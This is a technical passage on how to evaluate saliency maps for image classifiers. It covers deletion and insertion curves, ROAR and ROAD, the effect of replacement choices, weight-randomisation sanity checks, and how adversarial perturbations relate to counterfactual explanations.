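The simplest check is to apply the mask in a way the search didn't use. In the linear example, setting every mask value above 0.5 to 1 and every other value to 0 erases the faint mask and leaves the object mask unchanged. Other checks are to shift the mask by a few pixels or change the replacement. Fong and Vedaldi's simplified masks passed a test of this kind, since they lowered the score with blur, flat colour and noise. A failed check doesn't always mean the mask is adversarial, because a mask over the sea may fail with blur simply because blur doesn't remove the sea.

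Trying the masked picture on another network gives weaker evidence. Adversarial perturbations often work less well on a second network, but two networks can also rely on different parts of the same picture. If the mask works on both, that is some evidence that it isn't adversarial.

A second type of check uses a measure that the search did not optimise. Qi and colleagues recommend looking at insertion after a search for deletion. In one of their failures, restoring pixels in the mask's order did not change the score until almost the whole picture was back. They report that such failures are most common when the network's original score is below 0.01 or its label is wrong. In a smaller-scale example, their picture of a daddy longlegs, the search without added noise may have lowered the score merely by breaking each leg in one place, and the marked pixels were then a poor basis for recognising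 the animal.

A high insertion score proves little if the search optimised that score. Zhang and McMillan's unrestricted search did, and it scored 0.849 for a ResNet-50 on 3,000 ImageNet photographs, compared with 0.480 for RISE. Its deletion score was 0.207, the worst of the methods they compared.

One can test a method, rather than a single mask, by using it to explain an absent class or a black image. If it succeeds, its explanations for the correct class need separate confirmation. But a method can pass this test for a bad reason. Gupta and colleagues found that one earlier method scored well on soundness because it returned the same mask for every label, without searching for masks that would support the wrong ones.

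### Whether adversarial masks explain anything

Adversarial masks arguably show real behaviour. The network did stop recognising the cup once the swirls appeared, and an explanation is supposed to describe the network, not to please a person. Gupta and colleagues argue that what a person takes for an artefact may well matter to the network's decision. Fong and Vedaldi agree that artefacts explain part of a network's behaviour, but they exclude artefacts because they want to know how the network behaves in normal use, where such pictures almost never occur.

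Sagemüller and Verdier answer more directly that an adversarial mask may work through features that played no part in classifying the original picture. If so, the mask doesn't explain that classification, even if its effect is real.

Zhang and McMillan tested whether this happens. For each photograph, they switched off channels in the network's last feature block one at a time, each time choosing whichever most lowered the predicted class's score, until that score fell below half its original value. With these channels, which had supported the original prediction, still off, they measured how much of each mask's insertion score remained. Masks from the unrestricted search kept 79% of it on VGG16 and 82% on ResNet-50, while masks from the other methods they list kept 36 to 46%. Switching off the same number of random channels changed almost nothing.

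The unrestricted masks therefore worked mostly through channels that the original prediction had depended on much less. For convolutional networks, this is good evidence for the counter-argument. The evidence is weaker for transformers, where a similar test that hid image patches gave 0.453 for the unrestricted search and slightly higher values for two established methods. Setting channels to zero can also put a network into a state that never occurs naturally, so the percentages are better for ranking methods than for certifying a single method.

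The faint mask in the linear example is a harder case because it adds no foreign features, and every pixel it dims did add 0.01 to the original score. The mask correctly shows that slightly dimming these pixels lowers the score. But it is misleading about where the score of 10 came from, because it leaves out the 22,500 negative pixels that cancelled the background's positive ones.

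## Testing a saliency map by deleting and restoring pixels

A search can lower the score without finding the evidence for the class, so a saliency map needs a separate test. The usual tests are deletion and insertion, which record the score as pixels are removed or restored in the order the map ranks them. Both are still in regular use. For example, *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (Formby, Wang and Smith, 2026) used them to evaluate a new masking method.

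### The two curves

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, divided each photograph into squares of 9 by 9 pixels. They filled the highest-ranked square with random colours, ran the classifier, and went on to the next square. Their measure is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, which is the average drop in the score:

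$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \Big\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the photograph with $k$ squares replaced, and the angle brackets denote an average over images. A larger value indicates a better saliency map. The test stopped at $L = 100$ squares, or 15.7% of the picture, because the order of the irrelevant regions matters little.

Samek and colleagues compared three kinds of map with a random order, on 5,040 photographs from each of three collections. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network and divides it among the pixels, did best on all three. Samek and all four co-authors had helped to invent it. For a network trained on MIT Places, a collection of scenes, gradient maps beat the random order on that collection, at least for the first squares, but did worse than random on another collection, SUN397.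 Samek and colleagues attributed the difference to the SUN397 pictures lying outside the training data.

Petsiuk and colleagues remove the whole picture. Their deletion test sets the next few pixels to zero, runs the classifier, and repeats until nothing is left. The result is the area under the curve of the score against the share of pixels removed, and lower is better. Suppose the score is 0.9 on the intact picture, then 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0 as each further quarter of the pixels goes. Joining the points with straight lines gives

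$$0.25 \times \left(\frac{0.9 + 0.3}{2} + \frac{0.3 + 0.1}{2} + \frac{0.1 + 0.05}{2} + \frac{0.05 + 0}{2}\right) = 0.225.$$

The AOPC of the same five scores is 0.63.

Two thirds of the area of 0.225 comes from the first quarter, where the curve has only two points. With finer steps, the area would be 0.153 if the score had already fallen to 0.3 after 1% of the pixels were deleted, or 0.297 if it had stayed at 0.9 until 24% were deleted. The area also depends on the starting score. A picture whose scores are all half as high gets half the area, even though its curve has the same shape. Studies also differ in where they stop. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) mentions limits of 3.6%, 30% and 50% of the pixels. Areas from different papers are therefore rarely comparable.

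The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels, and a higher score is better. Petsiuk and colleagues chose blur because restoring an oval region to a blank canvas can produce something the classifier labels a balloon. For deletion, they kept the constant colour because a good classifier can infer what is in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

### Good scores for a bad order

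Petsiuk and colleagues describe the aim of deletion as fooling the classifier as quickly as possible. An attacker has the same aim, so the test can't distinguish an explanation from an attack. In the earlier linear classifier, each of the 50,000 pixels adds or subtracts 0.01, and only the object makes a net contribution to the score. Deleting the object's pixels in random order brings the score from 10 to 0 after 5,000 pixels. Deleting positive pixels from the background brings it to 0 after 1,000, without touching the object. If scores below zero count as zero, the areas under the two curves are 0.5 and 0.1. A smaller area counts as better, so the test strongly favors the background order.

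Insertion doesn't reveal the trick in this example, because restoring the same 1,000 background pixels raises the score from 0 to 10 just as fast. In deep networks, insertion often does reveal it, as in Qi and colleagues' search without the smoothness penalty. But a search can optimise insertion too. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* makes both scores differentiable so that they can be used as training objectives.

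Removing squares instead of single pixels helps avoid adversarial effects, just as using coarse mask cells does. Filling the squares with random colours, as Samek and colleagues did, also helps. They wanted a region to count as relevant only if replacing its content in arbitrary ways lowers the score, which excludes patterns that depend on one particular replacement.

### Lost evidence or an unfamiliar image

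Even with an accurate map, part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar look of the damaged picture rather than from lost evidence. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large that part can be by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to name the object was still there, even though the first network couldn't use it.

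Their remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the damaged training images, five for each setting.
4. Measure their accuracy on the damaged test images. A good map makes it fall quickly.
5. Do the same for a random ranking and for a simple edge detector, neither of which looks at the network.

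Testing 18 ways of making maps took 450 networks for each collection of photographs, and Hooker and colleagues used three collections. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient variant that discards negative signals on the way back) did no better than the random ranking. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single unaveraged map. Only two variants clearly beat the random ranking. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other takes their variance.

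Brocki and Chung got very different results with the same architecture and ImageNet. They blurred the pixels and didn't retrain the classifier. Plain gradients and integrated gradients beat a random ranking, and with 20% of the pixels blurred, ordinary SmoothGrad was the best of the four methods tested.

### What retraining measures

Part of the conflict arises because ROAR trains a new network on the damaged pictures, and that network can use evidence that the original ignored. If the original recognised chocolate sauce by the spoon, a map that marks the spoon is correct, but a network trained without spoons can learn to recognise the jar, so accuracy stays high and the map gets a poor score. *GANMEX* (2020) accordingly treats ROAR as a measure of how well a method finds the key features of a dataset, and AOPC as a measure for one particular model.

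Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration illustrates this, perhaps more than they intended. They generated examples with 16 input values:

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\,\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}, \qquad y = (z > 0)$$

The label $y$ depends on $z$, which appears only in the first four inputs because the other entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are zero. They then removed the inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it held until those twelve, 75% of the inputs, were gone. They conclude that only ROAR detects the bad ranking. But all 16 inputs share the noise $\eta$, and a least-squares model uses the twelve to subtract that noise from the other four. The original model therefore did depend on the twelve, as the test without retraining showed, while ROAR correctly showed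 that the remaining data can predict the label without them.

A second weakness is that the shape of the removed region can reveal the label. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right, and a perfect map covers the object exactly. Every damaged picture then has a grey patch on the side where the object was. A retrained network can predict the label from the patch, so accuracy stays at 100% and ROAR scores the perfect map as worthless.

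*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* separates this leak from the rest. Write $I(A;B)$ for mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. With $C$ the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the damaged picture,

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x').$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third, which is subtracted, is the information the mask would still add after seeing the damaged picture. In the left-or-right task, the remaining pixels hold 0 bits and the mask holds 1. A grey patch makes the mask fully visible, so the third term is 0 and the total is 1 bit, enough for perfect accuracy. If the filling hides where the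 patch was, the third term is 1 and the total is 0, which correctly matches the first term.

ROAD, "remove and debias", therefore fills the gaps by noisy linear imputation, the weighted averaging of neighbouring pixels described earlier. Hiding the mask this way also makes retraining nearly unnecessary. The rankings of methods with retraining were similar to those without it, with rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.94, and skipping retraining reduces computation by up to 99%. The test can then use the original classifier, which removes the objection about spoons and jars. ROAD also reduced a long-standing inconsistency, in which the ranking of methods depended on whether the most or the least important pixels were removed first.

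*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD favour blurry maps. In a ROAR test on the small CIFAR-10 images, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations did slightly better than its own method, and that smoothing that method's maps removed the difference. Smoothing adds no information about the network, but it probably helps because scattered gaps are easier to fill than a solid block. For integrated gradients, whose maps are speckled, accuracy in the same test didn't drop until 70% of the pixels were removed.

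### Rankings that change with the replacement

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, measured how much the choice of replacement for deleted pixels affects the results when the classifier isn't retrained. They ran the deletion test on a ResNet-50 with more than 15 explanation methods and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Across the study they used 11 replacements, including black, the dataset's average colour, several kinds of noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the replacement, both on the ResNet-50 and on a vision transformer. A researcher can therefore look for a replacement that favours a particular method.

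The problem exists even for linear classifiers. If removing pixel $i$ lowers the output by $\Delta_i$, and $u_i$ is the $i$-th pixel to go, the scores after each of the $d$ removals add up to

$$d\,f(x) - \sum_{i=1}^{d} (d - i + 1)\,\Delta_{u_i}.$$

A drop in the score carries over to every later step, so the best order deletes the pixels with the largest drops first. Replacing pixel $i$ with black causes a drop of $\Delta_i = w_i x_i$. Gradient times input, integrated gradients, RISE and single-pixel occlusion all rank pixels by this quantity and are therefore optimal. Darkening each pixel by a random amount that averages 0.5 gives $\Delta_i = w_i/2$, which makes plain gradients and SmoothGrad optimal. In the earlier two-pixel example, with weights $(3, 1)$ and values $(0, 0.8)$, the drops are $(0, 0.8)$ with black and $(1.5, 0.5)$ with darkening, so the best order reverses.

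Picard and colleagues prove the second case for noise between 0 and 1 added to each pixel, but their proof has a sign error. Such noise brightens pixels on average and raises the output wherever the weight is positive, so the best order is the reverse of the gradient order. Their conclusion still holds, because the best order depends on the replacement either way.

Insertion seemed to avoid this problem. Its rankings barely changed with the replacement on the ResNet-50, although they were somewhat less stable on the transformer. Picard and colleagues argue that the rankings are stable because insertion relies too heavily on out-of-distribution images. They measured each intermediate image's distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal activations, and found that about 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images. Because insertion starts from a fully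 replaced image, it favors the maps that bring the image back into distribution fastest.

Most of the deletion score came from fairly ordinary images, partly because the classifier's output is highest at the start, so the area under the curve builds up there. The *differences* between two maps' scores may still come from less ordinary images.

Two earlier papers, *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) and *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), had also preferred deletion because it stays close to the original photograph. Both introduced competitors to RISE, which does very well at insertion, so the argument favored their own methods. *Making Sense of Dependence* adds that sharp maps tend to do well at deletion and spread-out maps at insertion, which may explain much of RISE's success at insertion. Symmetric relevance gain, which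 subtracts one score from the other, was supposed to give stable rankings, but the rankings still changed when Picard and colleagues tried it with 12 methods and 10 replacements.

### A replacement made for one network

Picard and colleagues want a replacement for deleted pixels that removes information but keeps the image similar to those the network was trained on. None of the usual replacements did both, because those that removed more information also made the images less like the training images. When the replacement filled the whole image, the ResNet-50 often still predicted some class with confidence. They also reject inpainting, because it can restore the deleted evidence, as with the car's wheel.

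They propose computing an image that the network itself treats as empty:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \big\lVert f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big) \big\rVert^2$$

Here $f_\ell$ gives the activations just before the last layer. The inverse Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ builds an image from waves whose strengths $r$ are fixed at the dataset's average, which gives it roughly the mix of coarse and fine detail found in photographs. The search adjusts only the phases $\varphi$, which determine where the waves line up. If the search brings the activations to zero, the logits equal the last layer's constants. The image looks different for every network, and it removed more information than the usual replacements while staying closer to the training data.

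The search isn't guaranteed to find the best image, as Picard and colleagues acknowledge, and someone has to repeat it for every network. The zero activations apply to a picture made entirely of the replacement, but nearly every step of the test mixes the replacement with pieces of a photograph. The image is also optimised against the network, much as an adversarial perturbation is, so its effect may depend on the same weaknesses. Finally, a better compromise between removal and familiarity isn't yet evidence that the resulting ranking of methods is right.

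### What each test measures

Some disagreement between the tests would remain even with a perfect replacement for the deleted pixels, because the tests measure different things. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) rewrites eight criteria in a common form and sorts them into three groups. Deletion and AOPC measure dependence, meaning whether disturbing the marked pixels changes the score. Insertion measures retained support, meaning whether the marked pixels are enough for a high score. Correspondence criteria measure whether the map's values predict how much the score changes.

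Dependence and retained support can rank the same two maps in opposite orders. In the photograph of two dogs, let one map mark a whole dog and another mark both heads. The scores are invented:

| Map | Score with only the marked region visible | Score with it removed |
|---|---|---|
| One whole dog | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Both heads | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The first map is better on retained support and the second on dependence, and neither result is a mistake.

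Explanation infidelity is an example of correspondence. It is the average squared error when the map predicts how far the score will fall:

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the map's values, $s$ is the score and $I$ is what is subtracted from the image. If removals hide the left dog, the right dog or both, equally often, the Shapley values of 0.45 per dog have an error of 0.12, and the single-patch drops of 0.02 have an error of 0.25. If only one dog is removed at a time, the single-patch drops are exact and the Shapley values are far off. So even under this one criterion, which map does better depends on the choice of removals.

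Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement, and that the remaining requirements depend on what the explanation is used for. This is convincing for the example of the two dogs, but less reassuring about Picard and colleagues' results, where the claim being tested stays the same and only the fill colour changes. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of replacement pixels is part of the claim or a source of measurement error. Their scheme does not cover ROAR, because ROAR changes the model.

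### Randomising the weights

Another check changes the network instead of the image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues reason that a network's weights hold everything it has learned, so a map that is useful for debugging must change when the weights do. They randomize the weights all at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or in one layer at a time, and compare the new map with the original. They also compare maps from a network trained on correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels.

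*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. It lists the measures of similarity as rank correlation, structural similarity, and the correlation between histograms of the maps' gradients. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that randomizing the last layer of an Inception network brought the rank correlation between the new integrated gradients map and the original close to zero.

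If a method's maps stay the same when the network's weights are randomized, the method is probably tracing the picture's edges, and its maps are poor evidence of what the network learned, however well they outline the object. Passing this test proves much less than failing it, because a method that returned new random noise every time would pass perfectly. The gradient of a linear classifier would also pass because it follows the weights exactly, yet it is the same for a picture of a truck as for a picture of a beach.

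Failing isn't always conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed, so the outcome depends on the pictures and the task. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* adds that it may also depend on how the random weights are drawn.

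A network with random weights gives almost every class a tiny score, so a mask search using the deletion game has almost nothing to lower. The resulting mask mostly reflects the starting shape and the penalties. It is still useful for comparison, because if it resembles the mask from the trained network, those two factors may explain much of the original result.

### A procedure for testing maps

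In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) give a good example of how to run the deletion test. They wanted maps that could justify a detector's verdict that a photograph in a product review was made by AI. They accepted a map only if deleting what it highlighted changed the detector's score more than deleting what the best trivial control highlighted, with the confidence interval for the difference entirely above zero. The controls were random noise, a blob in the centre and an edge map. On the detector they chose, 12 of 17 methods beat the random control on edited photographs and 8 did on fully generated ones. On an earlier detector, which called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, no method beat the random control. A ranking of methods for one classifier therefore shouldn't be carried over to another.

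Combined with the other results, this suggests the following steps:

1. Decide what the map is supposed to show. Use deletion if the claim is that the score depends on a region, insertion if the claim is that the region is enough, and infidelity if anyone will read the values as amounts.
2. Randomise the network's weights and recompute some maps. Also repeat the method on the trained network, to see how much its maps vary anyway.
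3. Delete patches rather than single pixels, using at least three replacements, such as blur, the average colour and noisy linear imputation. Run each both with the most important patches first and with the least important first.
4. Put the controls through the same test. Add maps from other photographs, shifted at random as Brocki and Chung did. These are as blurry or as speckled as the real maps, so they allow for the advantage that smooth maps have.
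5. Compare the map with each control image by image, and compute an interval for the average difference. Keep near-duplicates together when resampling, since Kuturin and colleagues' 368 edited photographs showed only 217 different scenes.

ROAR belongs on this list only when the question is about the dataset. A report should give the full curves as well as the areas under them, the starting scores, and whether the score is a softmax probability or a logit. It should also state the patch size, the share of the image removed, every replacement tried (including those that gave the map poor results), and the number of images.

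A method should be rejected if its maps look the same after the model's weights are randomized, unless it passes on a task where the right answer is known. Its maps also shouldn't count as evidence of what the classifier depends on if it can't beat the best control under any replacement that demonstrably removes information. An interval that includes zero may only mean that there were too few images, as Kuturin and colleagues point out, but until someone tests more, the map shouldn't justify a decision. If a method beats the control under one replacement and loses to it under the others, the result holds only for that replacement.

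One can test a photograph's saliency map by comparing its deletion area with the deletion areas of 100 shifted maps from other photographs. If more than about five of the shifted maps do as well, there is no good reason to believe that the map shows anything specific to that photograph.

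## Explanations computed with adversarial perturbations

Most of the methods described so far try to prevent the search for an explanation from producing an adversarial attack. Some researchers instead start with an attack and restrict it until a person can learn something about the classifier from the result.

### The smallest change that flips a label

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to an input that would have led to a different decision. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) gives the example of a rejected loan applicant who learns that the bank would have agreed if she had earned €5,000 more a year and had one loan fewer. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed such explanations for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They drew on the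 philosopher David Lewis, who held that "if S had happened, Q would have happened" is true when Q happens in the possible world most like ours in which S happens. For a classifier, the possible worlds are the other inputs it could have received.

To find a counterfactual, a search minimises

$$d(x, x') + \lambda\, d'\big(f(x'), y\big),$$

where $x$ is the original input, $x'$ the altered one, $y$ the desired outcome, and $d$ and $d'$ measure distance. Szegedy and colleagues' search for adversarial examples has the same form, so an adversarial image fits the definition of a counterfactual explanation.

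It rarely explains anything, though, and a linear classifier shows why. If the label depends on the sign of $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, the smallest Euclidean change that brings the output to zero is

$$\delta = -\frac{f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

ignoring the limits on pixel values. This changes every pixel in proportion to its weight, so the pattern is the same for a truck and a beach apart from its strength and sign. It is the gradient map again, with the same flaw. Elliott, Law and Russell (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, point out that the same holds for most deep networks when the original and the altered image lie on the same linear piece of the network.

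The loan applicant also gets an answer in terms she understands. A person learns nothing useful from being told, even correctly, that the classifier would have labelled a photograph differently if each of its 150,528 colour values had been slightly different.

### Whether counterfactuals and attacks differ in kind

Wachter and colleagues regard adversarial examples as counterfactuals computed under different constraints from those suited to explanation. Attackers use a distance that favours invisible changes, while an explanation should change few features of the input. Adversarial images also seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, so they are not "possible worlds". On this view, an attack would become an explanation if it used a better distance and had to produce a realistic image.

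Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, agree that the two are formally equivalent but reject both of these differences. A badly chosen distance still gives a counterfactual, though a less relevant one, and attacks that work on physical objects are clearly possible. They argue that the real difference is in what the inputs mean, since a salary means something to the applicant but a single pixel value doesn't. They conclude that satisfactory explanations of deep networks will require finding out what the hidden layers represent.

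Freiesleben argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ in kind. A classifier that is always right has no adversarial examples, but it still has counterfactuals. For instance, the nearest image to a handwritten 3 that it labels differently might be a real 9. He therefore defines a counterfactual as the closest input with a different label, and an adversarial example as any sufficiently close input with a different and wrong label.

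The definitions also differ on distance. An attack still works if a smaller one exists, but an explanation that changes more than it has to can suggest false causes. For example, if the loan applicant's alternative input also changed her gender from female to male, she would think that gender affected the decision, even though it had no effect.

This also explains why the search usually returns an explanation when the input is a loan application and an attack when it is a photograph. Training photographs fill a tiny part of the space of possible images, and those of different classes lie far apart. The nearest image that the classifier labels differently is therefore probably unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier is unreliable on such images.

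The always-correct classifier shows that the two terms mean different things, but whether the new label is wrong is a poor guide to whether the change explains anything. In the photograph of chocolate sauce, blurring the spoon nearly eliminated the score, which almost certainly changed the label. The new label was wrong because the jar was still there, yet this was one of the most informative results in Fong and Vedaldi's paper. In Freiesleben's own example of an attack, an applicant gets a bank loan by claiming two more pets than she has, and the bank's engineers would surely want to know that this works.

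In practice, most researchers follow Wachter and colleagues and add constraints. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent, and bounds the distance between their solutions. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the usual failure for images, in which the result is close to the original and has the desired label but isn't plausible.

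Many recent methods therefore use a generative model to keep the altered picture realistic. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model and concentrates its edits on the regions relevant to the decision, which makes it over 30 times faster than its baseline. However, according to *Back to the Feature* (2025), diffusion models guided by an ordinary classifier often still produce adversarial noise. Adding a second classifier that resists attacks gives more meaningful edits, but the explanation then depends partly on that classifier as well as the one being explained.

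### Penalising changes inside the network

Elliott and colleagues need neither a generator nor a second classifier. An ordinary attack looks for the smallest edit that stops a network from recognising a bird, and that edit changes pixels all over the picture, not only on the bird. They suspect this happens partly because small changes can grow as they pass from layer to layer, so they penalise changes in the network's intermediate activations.

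They first define the margin of the current class $i$ over its strongest rival:

$$M(x') = C_i(x') - \max_{j \ne i} C_j(x')$$

The label changes once the margin falls to zero or below. The search then minimises

$$\big(M(x') - T\big)^2 + \lambda' \sum_{l} \lVert C^{(l)}(x') - C^{(l)}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \lVert x' - x \rVert^2,$$

where $C^{(l)}$ stands for the activations of layer $l$. The target $T$ is −2, $\lambda'$ is 10,000 and $\lambda$ is 1. A margin of −2 would be impossible for softmax scores, so the $C_j$ must be raw outputs such as logits. The last term is the attacker's usual penalty, and the middle one is new.

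Suppose two perturbations both change the label. One has a length of 1 but doubles at each of six layers, and the other has a length of 10 and never grows. The last term alone is 1 for the first and 100 for the second, so an ordinary attack would select the first. The squared changes in the six layers add up to 5,460 for the first and 600 for the second. Even if $\lambda'$ were only 1, the totals would be 5,461 and 700, and the search would select the second, which doesn't exploit the network's instability.

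To turn the perturbation into a saliency map, Elliott and colleagues average its squared size over the colour channels at each pixel and blur the result. With a VGG19, they tested localisation on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and deletion and insertion on 5,000. They ran the pointing game on VOC pictures with a VGG16.

| Method | Localisation error (lower is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing game |
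|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without the new penalty | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 81.2% |
| Attack with the new penalty | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 85.1% |
| Attack with the new penalty, times the gradient | 0.41 | – | – | – |
| Grad-CAM | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 86.6% |
| RISE | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 86.7% |
| Extremal perturbations | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 88.0% |

The penalty reduces the localisation error from 0.46 to 0.43, and also multiplying the map by the gradient reduces it to 0.41, the lowest in the comparison. Integrated gradients and excitation backprop both reached 0.44. With 2,000 images, the sampling error is about 0.01, so the penalised attack is roughly level with them. Elliott and colleagues also used the first 1,000 images to choose which layers to penalise, which gives their method a slight advantage. Extremal perturbations have the highest error here but the best score in the pointing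 game, as expected of a method that looks for sufficient evidence rather than whole objects.

The deletion and insertion scores are better evidence that the penalty helps. For the two attacks, the table shows results after the map was lightly blurred. Without the blur, the ordinary attack had a deletion score of 0.10, better than RISE, and an insertion score of 0.42, the worst in the comparison. This is the pattern Qi and colleagues warned about with adversarial masks. The penalty improved these scores to 0.07 and 0.54.

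As a control, Elliott and colleagues also included the difference between a photograph and a blurred copy of it, which can be computed without the network. It scored 0.14 on deletion and 0.59 on insertion, better than the ordinary attack in the table on both tests but worse than the penalised attack on both. So the penalty appears to turn a map that is worse than a simple image filter into one that carries some information about the network.

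Some maps marked things beside the object, such as the legs behind a lawnmower, the children near a tricycle or the people in front of an alp. Elliott and colleagues present the last two as failures. These maps did fail to localise the object, but the network may use people as evidence for a tricycle. Blurring the children and checking the score would show whether it does, as the same test did for the spoon.

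Even with the penalty, the altered pictures still look unchanged to a person. Elliott and colleagues attribute this to the number of pixels, since many tiny changes still add up. A reader learns where the attack changed the picture but can't see the change itself, so the result works as a saliency map rather than as a visible counterfactual.

### One perturbation for a whole class

An attack on one photograph partly reflects the peculiarities of that photograph. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020), in *Attack to Explain Deep Representation*, wanted to learn about the classifier in general, so they look for a single perturbation $p$ that pushes many photographs towards the same class:

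$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[P(\text{target class} \mid x + p)\big] \ge \gamma, \qquad \lVert p \rVert_2 \le \eta$$

They set $\gamma$ to 0.8 and $\eta$ to 10. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour picture, a length of 10 changes each value by about 7 steps out of 255. The search works as follows:

1. Draw 31 photographs at random from a pool of 256, and add one "seed" image that stays the same throughout.
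2. Apply the current perturbation to all 32, and compute the gradients for the target class. Scale the average gradient of the 31 photographs to match the seed's, and give the two equal weight.
3. Combine the result with those of earlier steps, much as Adam does. Try a step in each direction and keep the one that gives the target class a higher average probability.
4. Shrink the perturbation if it is longer than 10, and repeat until the average probability reaches 0.8.

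A second procedure then sharpens the pattern. It feeds the perturbation itself into the network's convolutional layers, finds the areas that cause strong activity, multiplies the perturbation by 5 there and removes it elsewhere. The attack then resumes, and the sharpening repeats every 50 steps until step 300.

Using many photographs matters because their gradients partly cancel. If each gradient consists of a shared part and an unrelated part, averaging 31 of them shrinks the unrelated part by a factor of about 5.6. The shared part moves almost any picture towards the target class. Earlier perturbations computed to fool a network on many images pushed them towards arbitrary labels, and their patterns looked regular but didn't resemble any object.

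With one target class, recognisable shapes such as nails and centipedes appeared. These shapes must come from the network, because the pool contained no photographs of the target class. Different seeds gave different patterns for the same class. Similar patterns appeared for VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-V2.

Such a pattern shows what the network associates with a label. If the network has learned that chocolate sauce comes with spoons, the pattern for that class might contain a spoon. The pattern can't show whether the spoon mattered in a particular photograph, because the search doesn't use the evidence in that photograph. The pattern's position doesn't show this either. When Jalwana and colleagues covered the same 64 by 64 patch in every photograph with a flat colour, the centipede pattern moved to or near that patch.

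Jalwana and colleagues argue that these patterns greatly weaken the claim that deep networks see the world differently from people. But the same networks still misclassify images altered by perturbations that look like noise, so they seem to use features that people recognise as well as features they don't. The sharpening step also favours patterns that strongly activate the deeper layers. The evidence for recognisable shapes consists of example pictures shown with their labels, and asking people to name the class from the pattern alone would be a stronger test.

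### Clearer maps from adversarially trained networks

Jalwana and colleagues also attacked a network trained to withstand attacks, using a larger perturbation limit of 40. The perturbations turned the seed images into detailed pictures of the target class. Gradient maps of such networks are clearer too.

The linear classifier offers a possible reason. Suppose pixel $i$ supports the correct class by $w_i \mu_i$ on average. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to $\epsilon$ can reduce that support by $|w_i|\,\epsilon$. If $\mu_i$ is smaller than $\epsilon$, this reduction is larger than the pixel's average support, so adversarial training pushes its weight towards zero. The pixels that keep their weight have large, reliable differences between the classes, which people are also more likely to notice.

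In *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) reviewed the early evidence that robust networks are more interpretable, which came from several research groups but consisted mostly of visual impressions. They then tested whether making networks more interpretable also makes them more robust. They trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to have gradients that match clear target maps, and this improved robustness. The target maps came from an adversarially trained network, so the new networks may have copied its robustness. Noack and colleagues think this doesn't fully explain the result, because target maps made with SmoothGrad, which look clearer, improved robustness further.

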